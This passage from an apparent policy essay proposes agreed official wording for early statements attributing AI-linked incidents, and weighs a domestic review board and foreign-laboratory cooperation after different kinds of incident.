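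The easiest substitute to adopt is agreed wording for early statements. An official might say, "Investigators found a model published by a Chinese company. They do not know who ran it." A government could adopt such wording on its own, train its press officers to use it and require its agencies to attach a probability to any claim about a culprit. South Korean police did something similar with their warning about internet addresses. The wording would not bind legislators or candidates, and a president could ignore it, but reporters would notice a departure from published wording.

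Washington could start with the agreed wording, since that needs neither a treaty nor a new law. The domestic board would help most if an American system had failed, and the foreign laboratories would help most if the attackers had used an open-weights model. All three would do much less after a cyberattack of unclear origin, because the decisive evidence would be on foreign servers and in intelligence files. The two governments would most need the full protocol after such an attack, but they would also find it hardest to keep their promises then.
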